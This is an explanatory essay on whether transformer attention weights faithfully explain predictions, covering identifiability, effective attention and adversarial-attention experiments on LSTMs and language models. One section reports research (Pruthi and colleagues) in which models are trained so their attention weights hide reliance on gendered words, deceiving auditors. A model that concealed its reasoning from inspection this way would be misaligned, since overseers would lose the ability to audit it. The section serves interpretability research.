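# Whether attention weights can explain a transformer's predictions: identifiability and effective attention

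## How an attention head works, and what an explanation must do

A transformer is a neural network that processes text, or any other sequence, by repeatedly mixing information between positions. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced it for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*, and today's large language models descend from it. Components called attention heads do the mixing. For each position, a head computes a row of attention weights, which are non-negative numbers that sum to one and set how strongly the head draws on every position. The weights are easy to extract and draw, and people often read them as an explanation of what the model did, taking a large weight on a word to mean that the word mattered. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, still describe this as a standard way to interpret large language models, although they think it leaves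 out too much.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) formalized the doubts about using attention weights as explanations by proving that, for long enough inputs, many different sets of weights produce exactly the same output. How much this weakens such explanations depends on what a head does with its weights and what one wants from an explanation.

### From tokens to A times T

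The model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a vector of d numbers. Stacking these vectors gives a matrix E with one row per position, so the number of rows is the sequence length, d_s.

A head multiplies each row of E by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector for each position. Queries and keys have d_k entries, and value vectors have d_v. To score how much position i should draw on position j, the head takes the dot product of i's query and j's key (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) and divides it by √d_k. Vaswani and colleagues added this division because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and they suspected that large scores would make gradients too small for training.

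The softmax then turns scores into weights. It exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials in its row, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Even a very low score gets a weight slightly above zero. With the queries and keys stacked into matrices Q and K, the whole step is

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k)

and the head uses row i of A to average the value vectors: the result for position i is the sum over j of A_ij times v_j.

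That average has only d_v entries, while the rest of the model works with vectors of d. So the head multiplies it by an output projection H, which has d_v rows and d columns. Matrix products allow regrouping, and one can therefore project the value vectors before averaging them instead of afterwards. Writing W^V for the matrix that produces the value vectors,

head output = A(EW^V)H = A(EW^VH) = AT

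T = EW^VH is the transformed value matrix, with one row for each position. Many implementations also add a constant vector, called a bias, to the value vectors. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) showed that the form stays the same, because the bias becomes part of T.

BERT is a convenient example because most of the early studies of transformer attention used it. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a base version with vectors of 768 numbers and 12 layers of 12 heads, so each head has 64 dimensions.

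| Matrix | Contents | Shape | BERT-base, 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | input vectors | d_s × d | 128 × 768 |
| Q and K | queries and keys | d_s × d_k | 128 × 64 |
| V = EW^V | value vectors | d_s × d_v | 128 × 64 |
| A | attention weights | d_s × d_s | 128 × 128 |
| H | output projection | d_v × d | 64 × 768 |
| T | transformed value vectors | d_s × d | 128 × 768 |
| AT | the head's output | d_s × d | 128 × 768 |

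Vaswani and colleagues described a layer as placing the heads' averages side by side and multiplying them by one large matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) splits that matrix into one block per head. Each head applies its own block, the H above, and the layer adds up the outputs. The result is the same, and because it is a sum, one can analyse heads one at a time.

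The layer then adds the sum to the vector already at each position. This addition, called the residual connection, carries a position's own content to the next layer even if every head gives that position almost no weight, and A does not include this route. After a rescaling step, a small feed-forward network processes each position separately, the model adds its output in the same way, and the next layer begins. Elhage and colleagues treat the vector at a position as a running sum of the original token vector and whatever the layers have added since.

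BERT's heads use positions to both the left and the right. GPT-type models generate text one token at a time and must not use later positions, so they apply a causal mask, which sets the scores of those positions to minus infinity before the softmax. The corresponding weights are then exactly zero. Row 1 of A therefore has one non-zero weight and row 10 has ten, however long the input.

BERT also inserts tokens that are not words. Every input starts with a classification token, CLS, and a classifier built on BERT predicts from the final vector at that position. A separator token, SEP, marks the end of the input and the boundary between two texts. Neither token has meaning of its own, yet Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found in *What Does BERT Look At?* that SEP receives over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10. If attention were spread evenly over 128 tokens, two separators would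 together receive 1/64 of it.

### Why people read the weights as explanations

The habit of interpreting attention weights is older than the transformer. Earlier neural translation systems compressed each source sentence into one fixed-length vector and did badly on long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) had their recurrent network compute a new weighted average over the source positions for each word it produced. They interpreted each weight as the probability that the new word was a translation of a given source word. This interpretation came naturally because statistical translation systems had long used explicit word alignments.

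Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights as greyscale grids, and the alignments looked right. When the model translated "European Economic Area" into French, it skipped two words to put weight on "Area" for "zone", then moved back through the adjectives. For the "l'" of "l'homme", it put weight on both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun.

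Doubts appeared within a few years. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compared attention with the output of a conventional alignment program and reported that the two can disagree, and that attention arguably does not serve as a word alignment. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) examined similar disagreements, for instance at the target words "will" and "come", and initially left open whether they were mistakes or useful. Drawing on words other than the one being translated may help a model translate it.

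The transformer produced many more grids of attention weights to examine. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned interpretability as a possible "side benefit" of their design and printed examples of heads that seemed to follow sentence structure. In *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, Vig (2019) released a tool that displays the attention of BERT and GPT-2 for a single head, the whole model or individual neurons, reasoning that attention can help interpret a model's decisions.

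Clark and colleagues measured how well each of BERT's 144 heads identifies syntactic relations. For each word, they took the other word that received the most weight as the head's prediction. One head in layer 8 correctly matched direct objects to their verbs 86.8% of the time, against 40.0% for the best rule that picks the word a fixed number of positions away. Another head matched determiners to their nouns 94.3% of the time, against 51.7% for the best such rule. No single head did well on syntax as a whole; the best reached 34.5%, against 26.3% for the fixed-distance rule.

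These regularities are real, and nobody had trained the heads to produce them. Clark and colleagues called attention "naturally interpretable" because a weight has a clear meaning: how much a word counts when the head computes the next vector for the current word. This correctly describes A, but it concerns only one average inside one head. A head that reliably finds direct objects may still have no effect on whether BERT classifies a review as positive.

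### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that discussions of attention often confuse. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility does not depend on whether the model's prediction was correct.

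An explanation can have one property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust predictions with highlighted content words, doubt those with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. In their more worrying case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes that explanation to be the model's actual reasoning.

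On this definition, human approval of an explanation is no evidence that it is faithful. When Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that their alignments "agree well with our intuition", they were describing plausibility. The satisfaction of seeing a line run from a pronoun to its antecedent also reflects plausibility.

Faithfulness is harder to test, partly because no one has an agreed formal account of a model's "reasoning process". Jacovi and Goldberg found three working assumptions behind the tests in use:

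- Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way.
- A model that decides similarly on similar inputs reasons similarly about them.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

Jacovi and Goldberg do not claim that these assumptions are true. A heat map can count as an explanation only under the last one, because it marks some parts of the input as more relevant than others. A researcher can check this by erasing those parts. They also argue against a yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something and a determined critic will always find a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

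### Three questions about one prediction

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) argued in *Attention is not not Explanation* that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the definition of explanation. Someone who asks why a model classified a film review as negative might want to know where a certain head drew its information from, which words of the review mattered to the classification, or what change would have reversed it.

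A head's output is a weighted average, and the attention weights are its coefficients, so they show exactly how much the head draws from each position. They show this only for one head in one layer. From the second layer on, the vector at a position already contains information from other words, so the weight on a position is not the weight on its word alone.

Finding out which input words mattered to a prediction requires considering the entire path from input to prediction. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue that most people who cite attention as an explanation want to know which words mattered, and that they should use saliency methods, which address that question directly. Many of these methods rely on the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an input changes. Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity, which is the gradient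 itself, from saliency, the marginal effect of the input actually present. Suppose the output is 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 5. The output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, but all of its value comes from x₂. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 0 for x₁ and 5 for x₂, which is what each contributes to the output.

To learn what would have changed the prediction, we have to change something and run the model again. The obvious choice is to blank out a word, but Bastings and Filippova warn that the resulting text may be unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction can change for that reason alone. Another choice is to keep the words and alter the attention weights, as Jain and Wallace did in 2019.

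The answers can differ, as they do for SEP in BERT. SEP receives very high attention weight in the middle layers, but Clark and colleagues found from the gradients that changing this weight somewhat would hardly alter BERT's output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports a similar result for recent language models that were told not to use a particular word but sometimes used it anyway. In the hardest cases, the forbidden word's mention in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it obeyed, and the words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. These averages do not explain why the model failed in some cases and obeyed in others, and the paper treats attention weights as a routing signal that does not directly indicate what information the model uses.

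### When an output fixes the weights behind it

Brunner and colleagues instead asked whether a head's output determines its weights. They took the idea from Bellman and Åström's 1970 work on structural identifiability, which concerns whether observations could, in principle, uniquely determine a model's parameters.

Their illustration is a linear model with two unknowns, y = x₁β₁ + x₂β₂, and one observation. If the observation is 10 = 2β₁ + β₂, then (5, 0), (4, 2) and (3, 4) all fit, as do infinitely many other pairs, and no estimation method can choose between them. Adding a second observation, 7 = β₁ + β₂, leaves only (3, 4). If the second observation were instead 20 = 4β₁ + 2β₂, it would rule out none of the pairs, because it is the first one doubled. Only independent equations narrow the solutions, and the rank of a matrix is its number of independent rows or, equivalently, columns.

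The unknowns in a head are the d_s weights in a row of A, and each column of T supplies one equation. Brunner and colleagues call the attention weights identifiable if the head's output, given T, determines them uniquely. They note that the term is an analogy, because attention weights are not parameters but values the model computes anew for every input.

Different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose three positions have the transformed value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The weights (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) give the output (0.5, 0.5). Moving 0.1 of weight from the third vector to each of the others gives the weights (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and the same output, because the third vector is the average of the other two. Adding any multiple of (1, 1, −2) to the weights leaves the output unchanged. These multiples form the left null space of T, the matrix whose rows are the three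 vectors. It is called "left" because the row of weights stands to the left of T in the product. Its dimension is the number of positions minus the rank of T, here 3 − 2 = 1.

A row of three weights is also a point in three-dimensional space, and this null space is a line through the origin. Orthogonal projection onto the line splits the row into a part along the line, which has no effect on the output, and a remainder at right angles to it, which produces all of the output. Brunner and colleagues call this remainder effective attention. For (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), the part along the line is about (−0.03, −0.03, 0.07), and the remainder is one third for each position. The row (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) has the same remainder, and so does every other row with the same output.

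In BERT-base, T has 768 columns, which give 768 equations for 128 unknown weights. At most 64 of these equations can be independent, because every row of T comes from a value vector of only 64 numbers.

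## Experiments that change the attention weights and check the prediction

The example with three small vectors shows that different attention weights can give a head the same output, but not how much a trained model's attention weights can change before its prediction changes. Jain and Wallace (2019) tried to measure this in *Attention is not Explanation*, and most later experiments repeat theirs, correct them or extend them to other models.

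These experiments used bidirectional LSTMs rather than transformers. A bidirectional LSTM is a recurrent network that processes the words of a text one at a time in both directions and produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. The model used one row of attention weights to average the hidden states, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. There were no other attention heads, later attention layers or residual connections, so all the information that reached the final layer passed through that average. Attention therefore seems more likely to explain a prediction here than in a transformer.

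### Correlation, shuffling and adversarial attention

Jain and Wallace trained such models to classify film reviews, news articles, tweets and hospital discharge summaries, to answer questions, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient of the prediction with respect to the word, computed with the attention weights held fixed. The other was the change in the prediction when they deleted the word.

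They scored the agreement with Kendall's τ, which checks whether two measures rank each pair of words in the same order. It is 1 if the measures agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on only half. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, the average τ between weights and gradients was 0.37, which means they agreed on a little over two thirds of pairs. On 20 Newsgroups, where the model had to tell posts about hockey from posts about baseball, it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. The average was at most 0.47 on every dataset. Comparing the weights with the effect of deleting words gave similar averages, from 0.05 to 0.44. The gradients and the deletions agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average.

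When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a much simpler layer that processes each word on its own, the average τ between attention weights and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspected that the LSTM's lower correlation came from its hidden states, because each of these can contain information from the whole text, while a heat map assigns its weight to a single word. They also acknowledged that gradients are not ground truth and that a long tail of irrelevant words may add noise to τ. Noise alone would not explain why τ was so much higher for the simpler network on the same texts.

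Next they kept each text's hidden states fixed, randomly reassigned the attention weights to positions 100 times, and recorded the median change in the prediction. The model gave one film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the heat map highlighted the word "waste". Shuffling the review's weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006. The prediction also changed little in many other texts where a single word had a large weight, which is where a heat map looks most convincing.

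The best-known experiment is the search for adversarial attention, meaning weights that differ as much as possible from the model's own while leaving the prediction nearly unchanged. It needs a measure of how different two rows of weights are, and Jain and Wallace used the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For rows α₁ and α₂ with average m,

JSD(α₁, α₂) = ½ KL(α₁ ‖ m) + ½ KL(α₂ ‖ m)

where KL(α ‖ m), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum over all words of the weight in α times the logarithm of its ratio to the weight in m. Identical rows have a divergence of 0. If two rows put their weight on entirely different words, every non-zero weight is exactly twice the average at that word, every logarithm is log 2, and the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. It can never be higher, however long the text. The rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which overlap a little, have a divergence of 0.37.

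For each text, Jain and Wallace used an optimiser to search for adversarial attention weights that diverged as much as possible from the original ones, with a penalty if the prediction moved by more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). The divergence often came close to its maximum of 0.69. In the film review, the adversarial weights shifted attention from "waste" to "was", and the predicted probability was still 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so a heat map that highlights either one is misleading.

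The exception was the Diabetes task, in which the model had to decide from a discharge summary whether the patient had been coded as diabetic. For patients who had, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a great deal, and the search found only weights fairly close to the original. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words that almost determine the diagnosis.

### Checking the adversaries against a baseline

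Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing but objected to the shuffling and the adversarial search, which altered the weights of each text separately and ignored the component that computes them. They also objected that the experiments had no baseline for how much attention weights vary for ordinary reasons, which is needed to judge whether a given divergence is large. They ran four tests on the binary classification tasks.

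Wiegreffe and Pinter's simplest test was to train the LSTM with all attention weights fixed at the same value. If a model does just as well without learned attention, its attention weights can explain little about its predictions. The F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, a set of news articles, and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets from their later tests. Jain and Wallace's shuffling and adversarial results on those two tasks are therefore weak evidence against attention as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter kept the other four tasks, although the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of single sentences from film reviews, was borderline.

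They then trained the ordinary model with eight different random seeds and measured how much its attention weights varied between seeds. On SST the weights hardly varied, so the large divergences that Jain and Wallace found there exceed the normal variation between seeds. For the non-diabetic patients in Diabetes, the weights already differed widely between seeds. Finding adversarial weights far from the original ones is less surprising there, because retraining the same model can also produce distant weights.

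In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter used attention weights outside the LSTM. They built a small network that processes each word without access to its neighbours, and made it average the results with weights fixed in advance. They tried uniform weights, weights the small network learned for itself, and weights copied from the trained LSTM.

The fourth test produced another set of attention weights by training a complete second model, the adversary, rather than searching for weights separately for each text. The adversary was trained to reproduce the first model's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. Its training loss was the difference between the two models' predictions minus λ times the divergence between their attention weights, so a larger λ rewarded that divergence more. The adversary must compute all its weights from the text, using one set of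 parameters for the whole dataset.

| Weights used (F1 score) | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Small network, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Small network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Small network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
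| Small network, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The small network did better with the LSTM's weights than with its own on all four tasks. The adversary's weights were a poor substitute on every task except Anemia, where the task is to tell chronic from acute cases. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute that exception partly to the adversary staying closer to the original there. The test is good evidence that the LSTM's weights contain information about which words are useful. It is weaker evidence about what the LSTM relied on, because the small network is a different model, and weights could help it without having had much influence on the LSTM's prediction.

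Jain and Wallace's central finding survived in a reduced form, since whole-model adversaries do exist. On IMDB, one reached an average divergence of 0.405 with an F1 of 0.906, no worse than the original, and another, trained with a larger λ, reached 0.615 with an F1 of 0.905. On Diabetes, a divergence of 0.409 did not lower the F1, but at 0.646 it had fallen to 0.690. On SST, the adversary's weights could diverge almost without restriction. For a given change in the predictions, however, all of these adversaries' weights diverged less than those Jain and Wallace had found text by text, and Wiegreffe and Pinter called the earlier result "a considerable exaggeration". In their example, a review that begins "brilliant and moving performances", the text-by-text search put all the weight on one arbitrary word, whereas the trained adversary had to keep several words above 0.1.

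### Removing weights in order of size

An attention heat map implies a ranking of items by importance, which can be useful even if the exact weights are not. Serrano and Smith (2019) tested this ranking in *Is Attention Interpretable?* by deleting items from the top. Their main models apply attention to the words within each sentence and then to the sentences, and the tests changed only the attention over sentences. The models sorted Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews. To delete an item, Serrano and Smith set its weight to zero and scaled up the others so that they summed to one. Without this rescaling, the weighted average would shrink towards zero, giving the final layer an input unlike any it had received in training.

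Serrano and Smith first compared deleting the item with the largest weight to deleting a random item. Deleting the top item usually affected the output more, but even when its weight was 0.4 higher than the random item's, the two deletions often had nearly the same effect. In 7.6% to 12.2% of texts, depending on the dataset, deleting the top item changed the predicted class and deleting the random item did not. In 84% to 90% of texts, neither deletion changed it. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because these models typically spread their attention over ten sentences or fewer.

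They then kept deleting until the predicted class changed, which should take few deletions if the ranking is good. They compared four orders: by attention weight, by the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each weight, by the product of weight and gradient, and at random. Deleting by weight often took fewer deletions than the random order, but in many cases it took more than the gradient order. For 10 of the 16 models in which a recurrent or convolutional network processed the words before attention, the gradient order needed fewer deletions than the weight order in more than half of the test texts. The product often did slightly better than the gradient alone, but not always.

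Serrano and Smith concluded that attention predicts importance noisily and is not a fail-safe indicator of it. Their conclusion is less critical of attention than Jain and Wallace's, and it comes from an easier test. The test measures only how important each hidden state or sentence vector was to the model's last step, not whether that vector still represents the words at its position.

### Training the weights to mislead, or to matter

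All the adversaries so far exist to make a point about ordinary models. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, considered a developer who wants to deceive an auditor. They chose a set of "impermissible" words, such as "he", "she", "Mr." and "Ms.", and added a penalty to the training loss:

−λ log(1 − w)

where w is the total attention weight on those words. The penalty is zero when w is zero and grows without limit as w approaches one. The model remains free to use the words, as long as its attention weights do not show it.

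On one task, classifying biographies as male or female, the labels came from the pronouns. The simplest model averaged plain word vectors, which contain no information about neighbouring words. A strong penalty reduced the share of its attention on gender words from 99.2% to 0.8%, but its accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.2%. The same model's accuracy was only 66.8% when the pronouns were missing, so it must have been using them. Pruthi and colleagues found that when information cannot pass between neighbouring positions, models tend to make the vectors of the impermissible words longer. A small weight on a long vector can contribute as much as a large weight on a short one. It is easier for an LSTM to copy the information into the hidden states of permissible words, and its attention to gender words fell to practically nothing with no loss of accuracy.

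Hiding a model's reliance on the evidence can lower its accuracy. In another task, Pruthi and colleagues attached an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia to each film review and declared the whole review impermissible. When they forced the simple model's attention on the review down from 48.4% to 8.7%, its accuracy dropped from 70.7% to 48.4%, no better than guessing. Concealment worked best when a few words contained the information the model needed.

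They also tested whether manipulated attention weights could mislead people. Their model, which had to tell surgeons from other physicians, was biased by gender, partly because they had reduced the number of female surgeons and male non-surgeons in its training data. Participants who saw the manipulated attention weights came to believe that the model did not take gender into account. An auditor therefore cannot take low attention to a word as proof that the model ignores it, at least without knowing how the developer trained the model. These experiments do not prove that the weights of an honestly trained model are misleading.

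Training might be able to strengthen the link between attention weights and words as well as weaken it. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) noted that a classifier is trained only to predict the correct label, so the hidden state at a word need not retain any information about that word. They tried several remedies, including tying, which penalises the squared distance between each hidden state and the embedding of its word. Another remedy trains the model to predict masked words, as BERT does, while also classifying the text. They then replaced the trained attention weights with uniform or shuffled ones and measured the drop in F1, given here on a scale of 0 to 100.

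| Dataset | Ordinary model | Uniform | Shuffled | Model with tying | Uniform | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | −2.8 | −5.0 | 83.5 | −7.0 | −18.0 |
| AG News | 95.9 | −2.3 | −3.9 | 95.0 | −3.3 | −14.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | −9.8 | −14.1 | 91.4 | −39.7 | −43.2 |
| IMDB | 88.3 | −10.0 | −13.4 | 87.1 | −56.2 | −43.3 |
| Anemia | 92.4 | −21.6 | −22.4 | 91.3 | −31.4 | −27.6 |

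Tying lowered F1 by about a point at most and made the predictions depend much more on the attention weights. Attaching the word's vector to its hidden state increased this dependence far less on most tasks, perhaps because the model could still use the LSTM's part of the combined vector. Whole-model adversaries also became harder to find. For the same divergence in weights, an adversary's predictions had to differ more from those of a model trained to guess hidden words than from those of an ordinary model. Tutek and Šnajder were cautious about this last result because an adversary trained to copy another model's predictions, including its mistakes, may end up with similar weights for that reason alone.

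They count fragility in attention's favour because it leaves fewer alternative explanations. That seems right, but they also define faithful weights as those that favour the words a human reader would consider relevant. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction, that definition describes plausibility rather than faithfulness. The experiment shows that the tied model's predictions depend on where its weights fall, and that its hidden states are more closely related to the words at their positions.

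### Weights and informative hidden states

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, asked whether attention favours the hidden states that are most informative about the output. They measured this by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They grouped hidden states by attention rank, with the highest-weighted state from each text in the first group, the second highest in the next, and so on, and estimated each group's mutual information with the model's predictions. They then compared the groups' ranking by mutual information with their ranking by weight, using a version of Kendall's τ that gives more importance to the top of the list.

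The answer depended on how the model computed its weights. Additive attention, which passes each hidden state through a small layer before scoring it, had an average τ of 0.80, or 0.92 with an LSTM. Dot-product attention, the kind that transformers use, averaged only 0.45. The classifiers used a simplified form, with a single learned vector in place of a query, so this figure does not apply directly to transformers. Nearly equal weights were also poor guides to the order. When Wen and colleagues replaced the softmax with a variant that makes the weights more uneven, τ rose or stayed nearly perfect in 85 of 99 settings.

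Wen and colleagues also repeated Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training, and τ fell by no more than 0.09. They count this as robustness, but it also means that two heat maps with almost nothing in common can both pass the test. On AG News, the adversary's weights had a divergence of 0.664 from the original weights, close to the maximum, yet τ fell by only 0.05. Because the test pools hidden states from all the texts, it can show that large weights tend to go to informative positions, but not that the heat map of any one text is accurate. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that they traced the output back only to the hidden states, and that the step from there to the input words remains open.

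### Changing the weights of language models

A language model has hundreds of attention heads across many layers, and it chooses among tens of thousands of tokens instead of two classes. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested four small language models: GPT-2, OPT-1.3B, and the 1B and 3B versions of LLaMA-3.2. Average attention in these models falls quickly with distance. One hypothesis is that function words and punctuation keep earlier context available, in which case more attention to them should help.

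Relay-Aware Attention adds a constant to the score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark before the softmax, in all heads and layers. At the highest setting, the weight on these tokens rose by 16% to 24%, but the predictions barely improved. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant gain at any distance. OPT-1.3B gained 1.6 percentage points on average at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and lost 0.3 points at 40 to 90, for almost no overall change. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points.

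Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what these models do but does not drive it. Some of their evidence is thin. They ran both LLaMA models with only two random seeds, and they call their finding of harm to the larger one preliminary. They confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, whereas many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90, where something else may have absorbed the added weight. The shift was also small, a rise of 16% to 24%, even though adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by about 7.4. A small change in the weights with little effect is weaker evidence that attention does not drive predictions than a large one would be.

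A second experiment in the same paper gives mixed evidence. The models had to recall a name from one of four similar facts, and Dangal and Shakya counted how often the right name outranked the other three. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. They say this is the opposite of what the attention measurements would predict. But in their figures, OPT loses less attention over that distance (82% against 90%), so the model that kept more attention was also more accurate. The stronger evidence for their view is that both models improved as the fact moved further away and average attention to it fell. However, the spacing between the facts changed at the same time, which may have made the task easier.

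*DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result with a different choice of tokens. It also adds a constant to certain scores in all heads, but uses the model's own retrieval heads to select the tokens. Retrieval heads are a small group of attention heads that find relevant material in a long context. Earlier work had identified heads that, when the model copies a token, put most of their weight on its previous occurrence. *DYSCO* uses a broader definition. Given a question and many documents, only one of which contains the answer, it adds up the weight that each head gives from the question to the right document, and counts the top 1% to 2% of heads as retrieval heads.

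These heads remain accurate even when the model makes mistakes. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to follow a path through a long list of links, with only one correct link at each step. As the list grew, the model's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps the retrieval heads still ranked the correct link among the top 5%, but the absolute weight they gave it dropped sharply.

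DySCO is designed to restore it. Before producing each token, the method runs the model part of the way and averages the weights of the retrieval heads, with some carry-over from earlier steps. It selects the smallest set of tokens that accounts for 95% or 97.5% of that average, up to a fixed limit, and adds log 2 or log 2.5 to their scores in every head. Then it runs the full model. It requires no training, but generation took about 1.7 times as long in Ye and colleagues' implementation.

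With 16,000 tokens of links, Qwen3-8B's success rate on whole paths rose from 19% to 33%. The larger Qwen3-32B's rate rose from 21% to 33% at 32,000 tokens, but it had no room to improve at 4,000. At 128,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B gained 3.5 points on MRCR (finding one conversation among many similar ones), 6.7 points on LongBench v2 (reasoning over long documents) and 3.5 points on CLIPPER (judging whether claims about a whole book are true).

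DySCO's largest added constant, log 2.5, is about 0.9, less than half of the 2 that Relay-Aware Attention used at its highest setting. The size of the constant therefore does not explain DySCO's better result. The two studies also differ in models and tasks, but Ye and colleagues made a controlled comparison. Accuracy on the 16,000-token paths was 20% when they selected tokens with 16 random heads instead of 16 retrieval heads, barely above the unmodified model's 19%. It was 23% when they selected tokens once at the start and never updated the selection.

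So attention weights influence what a current language model produces, and the weights of a few heads identify the relevant tokens much better than those of heads picked at random. Averaging over all heads, as Dangal and Shakya did, can hide this. But DySCO still doesn't explain any particular answer, because it may select as many as 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, which is too many to serve as the reason for a single word.

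### Why a prediction may stay the same

A prediction that survives a change of attention weights does not prove that the weights were meaningless, because the task may be easy. A binary classifier outputs a single number, and the average IMDB review gives it 179 hidden states to combine, so many different mixtures can produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it." They point out that randomly shuffling the weights changed the predictions much more in question answering on CNN articles, the most open-ended task that Jain and Wallace tried.

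A trained model may depend on its learned attention weights even if the task doesn't require them. On 20 Newsgroups, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an LSTM with uniform weights from the start, and it lost less than one point of F1. When Tutek and Šnajder imposed uniform weights on a model that had already learned its own, it lost 9.8 points with additive attention and 35.2 with dot-product attention. The second experiment is more relevant to heat maps, which are supposed to explain a particular trained model, because the first tests only whether the task requires learned attention.

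Redundant evidence has a similar effect. Serrano and Smith note that a question about sport may mention the subject in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it. Deleting the sentence with the largest weight then doesn't change the prediction, even if the model was using that sentence.

The network can also create redundancy itself. In these LSTM classifiers the final layer is linear and the attention weights sum to one, so the final score is a weighted average of the scores that the hidden states would get individually. Tutek and Šnajder found that in an ordinary model trained on AG News, a single hidden state gave the predicted class an average probability of 0.887. With tying, the average was 0.615. The ordinary LSTM had spread evidence for the predicted class over nearly all the positions, including neutral words, before attention was applied, and an average of nearly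 equal scores hardly depends on the weights. This largely explains why Jain and Wallace could move the weight from "waste" to "was", since the hidden state at "was" probably already contained that evidence.

Shuffling the attention weights seems to matter less in models with more layers. In preliminary runs by Tutek and Šnajder on AG News, it lowered performance by 3.9 points in a one-layer model and by 0.1 points in a three-layer model.

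In the Diabetes task, by contrast, a handful of words decides the label, and little else in the summary can replace them. Of the six tasks that Wiegreffe and Pinter tried, Diabetes had the largest drop in performance when they made the weights uniform. The positive Diabetes cases were also where their trained adversary was least able to change the weights while preserving the predictions. When Tutek and Šnajder replaced the trained weights on this task with either uniform or shuffled ones, the F1 score fell to zero.

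## Why many sets of attention weights give the same output

Researchers who altered attention weights found their alternatives by searching, and each result holds for one trained model on one dataset. Brunner and colleagues instead proved that, for a single head and a fixed transformed value matrix T, infinitely many sets of attention weights A give the same output AT if the input is long enough. This holds regardless of what the model learned or what task it performs.

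### An example with three tokens

Suppose a head averages three tokens whose transformed values are the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) give 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.1. The weights (0, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.45, 0, 0.55) also give 2.1. On a heat map, the middle token would look dominant with the second set of weights and irrelevant with the third.

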